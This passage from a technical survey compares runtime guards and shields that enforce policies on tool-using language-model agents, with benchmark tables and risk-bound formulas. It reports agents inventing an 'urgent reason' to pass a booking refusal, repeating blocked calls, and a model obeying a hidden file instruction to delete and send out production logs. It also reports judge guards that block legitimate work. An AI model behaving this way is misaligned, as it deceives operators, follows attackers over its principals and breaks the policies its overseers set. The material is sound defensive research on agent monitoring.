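| Qwen3 (8B) | Bank | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | Bank | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34% | 61% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23% | 26% | Not tested |

The prompt shield raised the number of bank tasks that Llama 3.1, a small and fairly old model, completed reliably (on every run) from 0 to 39 out of 51. For Haiku 4.5, the number of retail tasks completed reliably rose by only two out of 57, well within the margin of error, though its average success rate on single runs rose from 29% to 41%.

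The prompt shield raised the five-run score in 31 of the 32 combinations of agent and domain. This consistency is better evidence than the size of any one gain, because the baselines are unstable. In one domain, for example, the unshielded Gemma 4 scores 23% in the main results but 42% in an appendix to the same paper. The gains tend to be smaller for agents that were already good at the task. None of the agents was a leading model when the paper appeared, so the results are weak evidence of how much such a model would gain.

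### Agents that repeat a blocked call

Anand and colleagues found that the most common failure in runs under other guards was stalling. The guard blocked a call without offering an alternative, and the agent repeated the call or tried other forbidden ones until it used up its budget. In one airline task, DynaGuard, the guardrail model from the camera-return example, blocked 50 calls in a row. It told the agent to get the user's confirmation first, although the manual required this only for certain actions. DynaGuard receives the executed calls but not the blocked ones, so it had no record of having already given the same explanation many times.

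The same problem affects guards that use fixed rules. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, lets developers write rules, each with a triggering action, a condition to check and a response. On the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class. In five of the runs, the agent never booked a flight.

The explanation an agent receives for a refusal can also encourage it to cheat. Without a shield, the booking tool rejected the business-class request with a message that business class required an urgent reason, and agents often invented one. MENTOR's message suggests economy class instead, and an agent invented a reason in only one run under MENTOR. MENTOR blocked that call because it accepts an urgent reason only from the user's request.

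The prompt shield's advice does not help if the agent ignores it. In a domain where agents treat patients, Llama 3.1 tried to give a patient milk without checking the inventory. The prompt shield blocked the call and suggested the inventory check. Llama repeated the blocked call, tried other calls and ended the run with the patient untreated. This was the only domain where the prompt shield lowered an agent's score, from 21% to 9%. With the token shield, Llama could not write the forbidden call. It checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient, and its score in the domain rose to 42%.

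The token shield was usually less useful than the prompt shield for stronger models. Qwen3.6 reliably completed 39% of the retail tasks with the prompt shield and 18% with the token shield, slightly less than with no shield. Boosting tokens may cause a capable model to make calls earlier than it should, although Anand and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How far ahead the other systems look

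This report has already mentioned three of the other five systems: AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez), Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) and VIGIL (Li and colleagues). The remaining two are Sapien (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), designed for general-purpose assistants, and Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), built around plans that a program checks in advance. All five can refuse a call before it executes, but most do not test whether a violation has become unavoidable. Unlike ProbGuard, none estimates how likely a violation is.

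| System | What it checks | Looks ahead to unavoidable violations? | Open duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | Position in the graph, and the call's arguments | Yes, but without counting the remaining calls | Refuses to let the agent stop, up to a limit |
| AgentLTL | The trace with the proposed call added | No | Scored after the run |
| Agent-C | The trace with the proposed call added, while the model writes it | No | Specification has to hold after every call |
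| VIGIL | Bans and preconditions, on the trace so far | No | Judged after the run |
| Sapien | Whether the extended trace begins a permitted sequence | Yes for the order of calls, no for later values | Agent may stop at any point |
| Soteria | The whole plan before the run, then each call | Yes in the plan, no during the run | Checked in the plan and at the end |

### Systems that detect present violations

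AgentLTL adds the proposed call to the trace and refuses the call if the extended trace definitively breaks a rule. Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to violations with a baseline that had no enforcement. In the milder response, the software blocks the call and sends a warning, but allows the call if the agent repeats it exactly. In the stricter one, it ends the run if the agent keeps breaking the same rule after three violations.

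Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of artificial task, with 360 runs per model and setting. The milder response improved compliance for five of the seven models, and the models rarely repeated a blocked call. For four of the seven, the stricter response, halting the agent, gave worse results than either the milder response or no enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez attribute this to the agent losing its chance to recover. Their measure also penalizes halting, because many of its rules require particular calls, which a halted agent can no longer make.

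The measure is a score from 0 to 1. Each rule has a weight, and the score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. A run that breaks a few minor rules still scores high, so the score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 300 short tasks. Half of its reward came from the compliance score and the rest from correct answers and similarity to a reference trace. On types of procedure that were not in the training tasks, the model's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. Training on the policy may reduce how often an enforcer has to intervene, but unlike enforcement, it does not guarantee that any particular call complies.

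Like MENTOR's token shield, Agent-C acts while the model is writing a call. It translates the policy into first-order logic, which can refer to individual calls and their arguments, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the new call would violate the policy. If so, Agent-C goes back and has the model rewrite the text that caused the violation, with a penalty on the original wording. It repeats this until the call complies or it reaches a retry limit. If the model's probabilities are not available, it resamples the whole call.

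Policies in Agent-C can also query the tools' data, which helps with rules that depend on facts not shown by any call in the trace. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the forbidden refund even though its instructions included the policy. When the agent ran under Agent-C, the software compared the payment methods, and the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a person.

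In experiments with commercial models, Agent-C raised policy conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy rose by three to five percentage points. The absolute figures differ between versions of the paper. For Sonnet 4.5, the preprint reports a rise from 71.8% to 75.2%, while the conference abstract by Kamath and colleagues reports a similar rise, from 66.1% to 69.3%.

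Kamath and colleagues define an agent as compliant if its trace satisfies the specification at every step. This definition works for a rule about what must come before a call. But taken literally, it would forbid the refund agent from issuing any refund, because the notice rule is unsatisfied until the agent sends the notice.

VIGIL enforces the written instructions that come with skills, which are packages of tools and guidance that vendors publish for agents. It converts each tool call into an event with standard fields, and a language model translates the instructions into rules about those events. An SMT solver then checks each rule against the recorded facts. If the facts contradict a rule, the solver finds a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with them, which points to the call that caused the violation.

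For this test, VIGIL treats anything missing from the trace as not having happened. This is correct for earlier steps if the trace is complete, but later steps may still happen, so VIGIL checks duties only after the run ends.

Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills from companies including NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of these as violations. In one case, the Databricks instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The agent's version check did not return the required result, but the agent still issued deployment commands. In another case, an agent using an NVIDIA skill kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. The skill set no limit on retries, so the agent broke only a general rule that Li and colleagues had added.

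### Systems that check what is still possible

Sapien writes a new policy for every task, because a general-purpose assistant has no fixed manual. A payment is appropriate if the user has asked for a refund and theft if the user has asked for a summary of an inbox. The policy has the form of a regular expression, a pattern that describes all permitted sequences of calls. In Sapien's notation, a dot means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", an asterisk means "any number of times" and 1 means "nothing". A policy for the refund agent could be:

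lookup* . verify . (1 + refund . notify)

Sapien permits a call only if the trace, with that call added, is the beginning of a sequence that matches the pattern. This tests for a bad prefix. After the refund, the pattern allows only a notice, so Sapien would refuse another lookup. The policy can also store results and compare later arguments with them, for instance to check that a refund matches an earlier payment. Sapien evaluates these comparisons only when the agent proposes the call. If the agent's search found no matching payment, the pattern would still appear to allow a refund, although no refund could pass the comparison.

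Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien provides safety but not liveness. Its lookahead does not make the agent finish, so an agent can stop after the refund without being blocked. In their tests, agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents did. They also analyzed whether an attacker with full control of the agent could carry out an attack using only permitted sequences. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools did.

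Soteria checks further ahead than the others. Before the agent makes any call, a language model writes a plan as a flowchart, with branches for different results. Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, then checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the policy. In one example, a plan for canceling a flight reservation omitted the required check that the passenger had not yet flown. Dafny rejected the plan before the agent had contacted the airline's system.

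A verified plan gives a shield the kind of strategy it needs, since the plan satisfies the policy for every result that the tools are supposed to return. Plans can also include duties, such as a rule in the Toolathlon tests that requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier accepts only plans in which every path that writes a file also reads it back. However, plans cannot contain loops, so a plan for the refund agent could include a second or third attempt at the notice but not an instruction to retry until it succeeds.

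The agent does not have to follow its plan, and Soteria uses the best partly verified plan if the planner has not produced a fully verified one after eight retries. A monitor therefore also checks each call against the trace so far. On airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor reduced them to zero for both models. Most of the protection therefore came from the monitor, which does not look ahead. The plan mainly helped by giving the agent an alternative after a refusal.

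Soteria aborts the run if a tool's result breaks the tool's contract, which specifies what its results must look like, regardless of the agent's choices. A broken contract means that the verifier's assumptions were wrong and its proofs no longer apply. Aborting is a reasonable response, but Soteria does so even when the policy still requires the agent to act. If the mail service returned an invalid confirmation after a refund, Soteria would stop the agent before it could try again to notify the customer.

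On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, Soteria had no violations with any of four models. He and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without a violation. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria's success rate was 88% on airline tasks and 90% on retail tasks, compared with 56% and 47% for the best alternative. On the Toolathlon tasks, its success rate was 9% to 19%, depending on the model, compared with at most 12% for the alternatives.

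He and colleagues conclude that safety and task completion need not conflict, but the Toolathlon results suggest that they sometimes do. Opus 4.6 completed 30% of these tasks without a guard, counting completions that involved violations, and 19% with Soteria. Some of the lost completions may have depended on breaking a rule.

### When the formula differs from the written policy

Soteria's monitor enforces the same specifications that He and colleagues use to count violations, so 100% conformance follows almost automatically if the monitor works. That score shows that the agent obeyed the specifications, but not that the specifications match the written policies. A language model wrote the specifications, and He and colleagues spent a few hours on each benchmark checking them. They corrected wrong ones and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the final specifications are probably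 better than those a company would have before its agent had made any mistakes.

A small error in translation can remove a rule's protection. In the refund agent's rule ¬refund W verify, "verify" stands for a successful verification. If a translator let it stand for any call to the verification tool, the formula would look the same, but a failed attempt would permit the refund and the monitor would report that the agent had complied. Anand and colleagues handle this by defining separate facts for a booking attempt and for a booking whose result confirms success. The translator still has to choose the right one for each rule.

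Translation errors can also block correct behavior. One set of instructions in VIGIL's tests restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The translation left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent rescheduled a single event. Li and colleagues found that such errors explained VIGIL's false alarms. An enforcer that halted on these alarms would have stopped runs that complied with the real policy, even though the enforcer's logic was correct.

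MENTOR's test traces should catch some of these mistakes, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between formulas and tests does not prove that the translation is right. A language model writes both, so a misreading of the manual could put the same error in both. The quality of the translating model also matters a great deal. In one domain, Qwen3 completed 64% of tasks in all three runs with specifications by Opus 5, but only 34% with specifications by Qwen3.8, a weaker model. A person who knows the policy should at least review the test traces, which are easier to judge than formulas. Anand and colleagues cite studies in which even experts had difficulty translating requirements into temporal logic.

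Sapien writes a new policy for each request, which leaves no time for human review. It reduces the risk of manipulation by showing the policy writer only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email or web page cannot influence the rules. If the request is vague, Sapien may still write a policy loose enough to permit harmful calls.

### When the labels are wrong

A correct formula can still produce a wrong verdict if its input facts are wrong. Under the ban on short flights, one mistaken label of "less than 500 km" would forbid every later flight on the route, because the formula never lifts the ban. The opposite mistake would let the agent book a flight that the manual forbids.

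Anand and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the labeler in MENTOR. The table shows how often Qwen3, as the agent, succeeded in all three runs.

| Labeler | Patient domain | Retail domain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 42% |
| Qwen3.6 | 2% | 40% |

In the patient domain, a shield with poor labels performed much worse than no shield. Without a shield, Qwen3 succeeded on 33% of these tasks even by the stricter five-run measure. In the retail domain, the choice of labeler made little difference. Good results in one domain therefore don't show that a labeler will work in another.

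Labeling is a narrow task that a small model can learn. The trained Qwen3-4B nearly matched GPT-4.1 mini in the patient domain, although its training data came from other benchmarks. A developer can also check a labeler against examples before deployment. If a tool can return structured data instead of text, its results don't need a labeler.

VIGIL works from commands, arguments and status codes instead of labels for free text. Its accuracy depends mostly on extracting these correctly. Without the component that identifies the arguments inside commands and scripts, it detected 64% of violations instead of 96%. It also missed a violation in a run where a script created an archive without encrypting it and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between archiving and deletion, but the trace contained only the call that started the script.

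### Formal checks and language models as judges

The alternative to formulas is to give a language model the policy and let it judge each call. This avoids translating the policy into a formula, and the judge can interpret free text. It can also apply rules that are hard to formalize, such as requiring an email to summarize a document faithfully. But its verdicts can be inconsistent or wrong. On the business-class task, DynaGuard blocked the first forbidden request in 12 runs and allowed it in two. In another task, the agent had archived a report as required, but DynaGuard repeatedly judged that it had not and prevented the agent from finishing.

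Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They assembled 152 recorded runs, 72 of which violated a policy, and tested VIGIL against three alternatives. These included Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the whole trace, and Progent, which sets rules for the arguments of individual calls.

| Guard | Violating runs detected (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
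| Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The judge raised slightly fewer false alarms than VIGIL but missed a third of the violations. Li and colleagues had chosen runs with policies that a program could enforce, which favors a system like theirs. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL detected 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge detected 297 with 34. A formal check thus seems most valuable when the verdict depends on the order of several calls or on whether two of them used the same file or value. A stronger judge might close part of the gap.

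Guards based on smaller models did worse. In Kamath and colleagues' tests with open models, average conformance was 38% without a guard, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. DynaGuard also blocked much legitimate work. With one of the open models, it reduced the share of retail tasks completed within the policy from 26% to 10%, while Agent-C raised it to 53%. Most agents in Anand and colleagues' tests also completed fewer tasks with DynaGuard than without a guard.

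Rules do not always work better than language-model judges, however. In tests by He and colleagues, three of the four models broke fewer rules on the Toolathlon tasks with NeMo Guardrails, which has a language model judge each action, than with the rule-based AgentSpec.

AgentSpec's results vary so much across these studies that they probably reflect the rules as well as the system. Each research team wrote or generated its own rules for AgentSpec and compared it with a system the team had built. The teams also disagree about what AgentSpec can do. Li and colleagues say it judges a single pending action without access to evidence elsewhere in the trace. Anand and colleagues report that its rules can read earlier calls and their results. In their tests, one such rule correctly blocked a software installation until the required check had returned a result. With Qwen3.6 as the agent, AgentSpec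 outperformed MENTOR on average single-run success in two of four domains.

The formal systems use language models too, to translate policies and label results. A translation mistake affects every run, but a reviewer can find it before deployment and correct it once, whereas a language-model judge can make a new mistake at every call. Formal checks are also faster. VIGIL's solver took about 0.3 seconds per trace, compared with 4 seconds for the translation, which a company can store and reuse.

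Developers can combine the two by limiting a judge to questions that only a language model can answer. Sapien asks its judge a yes-or-no question about specific values, such as whether the text of one email summarizes one document, while the automaton enforces the order of calls. MENTOR's labeler has a similarly narrow role. Both models still read text that an attacker may have written, so a malicious tool result could cause a false answer or label. The attacker could then satisfy the one condition the model was checking, but could not change the rules or skip the other conditions.

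## Acting on the probability of a violation

When the mail service is unreliable, an enforcer that only counts the remaining calls lets the refund agent pay with just one chance to send the notice, while a shield that assumes the service could fail any number of times forbids every refund. Most shops would allow a refund only if the risk of a violation is small, so the enforcer needs an estimate of that risk.

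The estimated probability of a violation depends on both what the agent will do and what the tools will return. An enforcer can assume that the agent will act as safely as possible, act as it usually does, or make the worst available choice. These assumptions can give very different estimates for the same state.

### The refund agent with a 5% limit

As before, each notice fails independently with probability 10% and all other calls succeed. The agent keeps sending notices until one goes through or it runs out of calls.

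| The refund is the | Calls left for notices | Risk of a violation | Permitted under a 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth call | 0 | 100% | No |
| Fourth call | 1 | 10% | No |
| Third call | 2 | 1% | Yes |
| Second call | 3 | 0.1% | Yes |

The agent may therefore pay on its third call or earlier, which leaves room to look up the order first. A game in which at most one notice can fail gives the same limit, but the developer must then guarantee that a second failure is impossible, while here the developer needs only a failure rate. In a shop that pays 10,000 refunds a year, about 100 customers would get no notice if the agent always paid on its third call, and about 1,000 if it always paid on its fourth.

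The limit has to apply to the call that creates the risk. An enforcer that halted whenever the current risk exceeded 5% would stop the agent after every failed first notice, causing a violation each time and raising the overall risk of a third-call refund from 1% to 10%.

The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with a relative limit. It computes each action's risk as Pranger and Könighofer's shield does, but only over a set number of steps. It blocks an action only if that risk is too far above the risk of the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action left.

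Their shield computes these risks during the run, and only for states the agent could soon reach. This makes large environments manageable, but the shield misses dangers beyond its horizon. With a horizon of one call, it would let the refund agent pay on its fourth call, because the violation could occur only later, when the run ended without a notice. For an agent with an open duty, the horizon has to extend to the end of the run. Könighofer and colleagues also can't guarantee that the calculation finishes before the agent's next decision, so the agent must be able to wait.

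In tests of the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, shielded learners did better than unshielded ones during training, but in most experiments they learned less safe policies. A learner that never experiences the consequences of a blocked action has little basis for learning to avoid it.

The figures in the table assume a conscientious agent. Suppose instead that, at each turn after a refund, the agent sends a notice with probability 90% and otherwise forgets and ends the run. With k calls left, the risk is:

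r(k) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × r(k − 1), with r(0) = 1

The agent immediately forgets the notice with probability 0.1. Otherwise it tries to send the notice, and the attempt fails with probability 0.1, leaving the agent in the same position with one fewer call. The risk of a violation is 19% with one call left, 11.7% with two and 11.1% with three. Further calls barely help, because most of the risk now comes from forgetting. To keep the risk under 5%, the enforcer would have to forbid every refund or stop the agent from ending the run while it owes a notice.

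### Learning an agent's habits from its past runs

To estimate the risk for a real agent, a developer needs to know how often it does things like forgetting the notice. Pro2Guard, which later papers cite as ProbGuard, derives this from recordings. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, describe four steps:

1. Record many runs of the agent.
2. Choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. Each combination of answers is one state.
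3. Count how often each state followed each other state, and convert the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
4. During a run, identify the current state and compute the probability of ever reaching an unsafe one. If it exceeds a threshold, intervene.

If h(s) is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state s, then h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · h(s′), where the sum covers the possible next states s′. h(s) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the run has finished safely. The formula includes no choice of action because the transition probabilities already reflect how the agent tends to act.

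In Wang and Sun's example, a household robot must never have a fork inside a microwave that is switched on. At the start of the task, the estimated risk of a violation is 4%, just under the threshold of 5%. Once the robot has put the fork inside, the risk rises to 34%. The system then intervenes, two steps before the unsafe state, while the robot can still take the fork out.

A transition that never occurred in the recordings would get a probability of zero, which could hide a danger. Wang and Sun therefore add a small constant to the count for every transition that is possible in the domain. For example, if the constant is 1 and a state occurred 100 times and has four possible successors, a successor that never followed it gets a probability of 1/104.

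A statistical bound determines when there are enough recordings. In one calculation for a chain of ten states, the estimates must be within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. A state with 400 recorded transitions falls short because the bound requires about 1,087. Every state must meet its own requirement, including the states just before a violation, which a fairly safe agent rarely enters.

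Wang and Sun compared Pro2Guard with AgentSpec on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model, running each condition five times. The table gives some of the results. In the last row, the system prompts the model to reconsider its plan instead of stopping the run.

| Enforcement | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
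| Pro2Guard, stop at 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Pro2Guard, stop at 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Pro2Guard, stop at 70% risk | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Pro2Guard, reconsider at 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |

When Pro2Guard stopped the robot at 10% risk, it prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also ended most of the useful ones. Completion fell by 49 percentage points, while only 41% of unprotected runs had become unsafe, so at least about 8% of all runs were stopped when they would have finished safely. With thresholds of 50% and 70%, Pro2Guard did worse than AgentSpec on both safety and task completion. Asking the model to reconsider gave a better balance. In that setting the robot completed 47.7% of its tasks, which the paper's abstract reports as 80.4% because it measures completion relative to the unprotected agent.

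In seven simulated driving scenarios, a 30% threshold predicted every violation between 0.8 and 39 seconds ahead, while a 70% threshold predicted a violation in only one scenario. The long warnings are less impressive than they look, because a 30% threshold can also raise an alarm when the road is clear. In the model for one of the collision scenarios, the estimated risk was 47% when the car was almost stationary with nothing in its way, 42% when it was moving on a clear road, and 57% when it was moving with another road user ahead.

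Wang and Sun did not test agents that use email or banking tools because they considered the benchmarks for these agents too predictable. The old recordings may also no longer match an agent's behavior if a company replaces its model or an attacker inserts new instructions.

### Sampling what the agent would do next

An enforcer can sample possible next steps from the current model instead of relying on old recordings. In May 2026, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith released a monitor that does this, described in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*. It uses a labeler, as MENTOR does, and formula progression. Before each action, the monitor samples several continuations and checks each one against the rules. The estimated risk is the share of samples that contain a violation. In the experiments, the monitor looked three steps ahead.

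The model writes these continuations without new tool results, because the aim is to estimate the probability of a violation before executing the calls. For the refund agent, the continuations would show how often the model omits the notice but not how often the mail service fails.

The monitor also uses LTL3, which never reports a violation of the notice rule, so the estimated risk would be zero however often the model failed to send a notice. A deadline solves this, for example by requiring a notice within two calls of each refund. Alamdari and colleagues use a deadline in one of their rules for a cooking game, which requires an agent that takes an item to examine it in the next step.

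Small samples also miss small risks. If an agent's true risk of a violation is 10%, a set of 20 samples will contain no violations 12% of the time. Checking a limit of 1% would take hundreds of samples, each several steps long, before every action.

When the estimate exceeds the threshold, the monitor can intervene in one of three ways. It can generate five candidate actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can add a plain-language version of the remaining formula to the prompt and tell the model to check its compliance. Or it can take the action from a second copy of the model, whose prompt covers only the rules, not the task.

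Alamdari and colleagues tested the interventions in a parcel-delivery problem, the cooking game and a simulated science laboratory, with 40 runs per method. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the rate of violations without a significant fall in task scores. This result is encouraging but limited, because a developer has to choose an intervention in advance, and the best of three will sometimes look good by chance. They also chose models weak enough that violations were not rare, so a more careful model would have less to gain.

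An enforcer could instead ask a language model how likely a violation is. Alamdari and colleagues mention this option. In other experiments, they asked models whether one event had followed another in a list of random events. Smaller models began to make more mistakes once the events were about ten steps apart. Leading models handled this simple question well, but their accuracy also declined with distance when the rule was more complex. Models that lose track of past events seem unlikely to estimate the probability of a violation reliably.

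### Combining the agent's choices with the tools' results

The calculation for the forgetful refund agent included both the model's habits and the failure rate of the mail service. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, give a general form of it:

r(h) = Σ π(a | h) · K(s′, o | s, a) · r(h′)

Here h is the complete history so far and s is the current state of the environment. The model chooses action a with probability π. The environment then moves to state s′ and returns result o with probability K, and h′ is the history with this action and result added. The value r(h) is the probability that the run will avoid every continuation on a list of forbidden ones. For a finished run, it is 1 if the run avoided them all and 0 otherwise. The risk of a violation is 1 − r(h) if the list is complete, but may be higher if the list has gaps.

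Shihab and colleagues use this number to adjust the model's choices instead of halting the run. They aim to produce the same mix of runs as letting the model run freely many times and keeping only the compliant runs. To do this, they multiply each action's probability by the value of r after that action, then divide by r(h). Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and half of its runs would violate the policy after the first action but none would after the second. The adjusted probabilities are one third for the first action and two thirds for the second.

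An enforcer that refuses only calls that make compliance impossible would leave the probabilities of both calls at one half, since the run could still comply after either. Its runs would comply, but in different proportions from the compliant runs the model would produce by itself. Shihab and colleagues measured this difference in a small customer-service workflow, where a refund requires authentication and proof that the customer owns the order. On a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap), refusing only those calls gave a distance of 0.742, whereas adjusting the probabilities reproduced the model's own proportions of compliant runs almost perfectly. In other tests the match remained this close even when only about one in 17 million runs would have complied without enforcement.

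The method works only for very small problems. A language model's next choice can depend on every word it has read, so two histories that are equivalent under the policy may still need separate calculations. In the worst case, the number of histories multiplies with every call, so 20 calls with five possible actions at each call can produce about 95 trillion sequences.

The method also needs control over the tools to be exact. When tools return random results, it has to adjust the probabilities of those results as well as the model's, but an enforcer can't control, for example, whether a customer's email arrives. Shihab and colleagues suggest accepting the tools' real results and aiming for the correct distribution of runs given those results.

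Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling (CARS) stores forbidden continuations separately for each exact history. Shihab and colleagues tried to reduce the number of sampling steps by storing them by policy state instead, so that a discovery in one run would apply to every similar run. In a fair comparison, however, CARS, the earlier method, needed about 6% fewer steps.

### A bound that holds for every agent

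A company may replace its agent's model every few months, and a risk estimate based on the old model's behavior is then no longer useful. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid this problem by using ordinary logs to bound the risk for any agent that makes only permitted calls.

The developer again describes the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write files or has made an irreversible call. The actions are types of tool call, plus "halt", which hands the run to a person. The shield permits halting in every state.

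Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability with which any agent that obeys the shield could reach an unsafe state within k calls, starting from s. V₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others. For a state that is not unsafe and in which the run has not ended:

Vₖ(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The maximum is over the permitted actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. Taking the maximum assumes the agent makes the worst permitted choice every time, so no agent limited to permitted actions can do worse, even one that chooses at random or uses the whole history. A probabilistic shield instead takes a minimum over the agent's later actions, because it assumes the agent will cooperate.

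For the refund agent, this gives a risk of 100% after any refund if the agent can end the run without sending the notice. If the shield permits only `notify` until a notice succeeds, even the worst permitted agent must keep trying to send it, as a conscientious agent would, and the risks return to those in the table for the 5% limit.

### From logs to a certified bound

The probabilities P are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and allow for the estimation error. For each state-action pair, they fix a number n in advance and use exactly the first n observations. Fixing n matters because an agent's earlier results influence which states it reaches later. The total number of observations therefore depends on their outcomes, which standard formulas for sampling error do not allow for.

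They then compute a radius for each combination:

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here m is the number of results the action can have, R is the number of combinations whose result is uncertain, and δ is the acceptable chance that at least one estimate lies outside its range. The calculation uses the most dangerous set of probabilities whose absolute differences from the estimates add up to at most β. This moves up to β/2 of the probability from the safest results to the riskiest.

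Suppose notify either succeeds or fails, there are 20 uncertain combinations, and δ is 5%. If 100 of the first 1,000 notices failed, β is 0.116 and the true failure rate could be as high as 15.8%. The probability that two notices both fail would then be at most 2.5%, so a 5% limit would still permit a refund as the third call. If there were only 100 notices and 10 failed, the true rate could be as high as 28%. The bound on both notices failing would rise to 8%, and the agent would have to pay by its second call.

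If the logs contain too few observations of an action in some state, the calculation uses the worst result the tool could return. It therefore treats an untried call that could cause harm as certain to cause it, even if the logs contain no accidents. However, the developer has to list every possible result, because leaving one out invalidates the guarantee.

Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no agent that obeys the shield has a higher risk than the computed bound. Besides the list of results, the theorem needs four assumptions:

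- The next state depends only on the current state and the action. This is the Markov assumption.
- An unsafe state is permanent.
- Halting is always possible and safe, which is not true while the refund agent owes a notice.
- The tools respond in the same way whichever agent makes the call.

A company can then replace the model without recomputing the bound, as long as the tools, permissions, facts and definition of harm stay the same. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield also covers every agent that obeys it, but they collected their data from a simulator that let them choose how often to try each action. Baheri and Wei's method works with logs of whatever the agent did.

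Their program also chooses the shield. It starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the bound falls below the developer's limit. It prioritizes forbidding actions that add a lot of risk and that a competent agent seldom needs, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. If no other shield meets the limit, the program permits only halting, which is guaranteed to be safe under the assumptions but completes no tasks.

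### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a seven-by-seven grid where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to cross the grid without entering a three-by-three block in the middle, and its moves went astray with probability 0.16. From 12,000 logged episodes and a limit of 10%, the program produced a shield with a certified risk of 0.072. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009, so the bound was correct but eight times too high. An adversary that always made the worst permitted move entered the block in 1% of 40,000 episodes, while a competent agent and a random one almost never entered it.

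More data narrows the gap. For the same shield, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. Because the program used only the first n observations, the shield forbade about half of the available actions, compared with a quarter if the program could have used all its data. Baheri and Wei repeated the procedure on 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below both the bound and the limit every time.

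The second test environment was a simulated file system. The agent had to change a file in a protected directory, but only after obtaining confirmation. Harm occurred if it gave itself write access to the directory before confirmation and then wrote or deleted something, or if it deleted files elsewhere and then sent a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent and contained no examples of harm.

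Baheri and Wei built several shields from these logs. One treated the estimated probabilities as exact. Because the logs contained no harm, it certified a risk of zero and blocked nothing, and an adversary caused harm in every trial. Another blocked every action that had occurred fewer than ten times in a given state. It was safe but blocked 80% of state-action pairs. The new method was equally safe and blocked 4%. A shield based on Bayesian estimates, which update a prior guess with data, was also safe and blocked 8%.

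They then placed seven agents behind the unchanged shield: the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with each model run at two levels of output randomness. Each agent ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to delete the production logs and send them out. The table gives the results for the scripted agent and for the models at the less random setting.

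| Agent | Unsafe episodes without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, so at 95% confidence the unsafe rate is at most 2% for each agent and averages at most 0.29% across all seven. Without the shield, the 7B model carried out the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked the model's delete call in all 39 and never interfered otherwise, so the model's success rate stayed the same.

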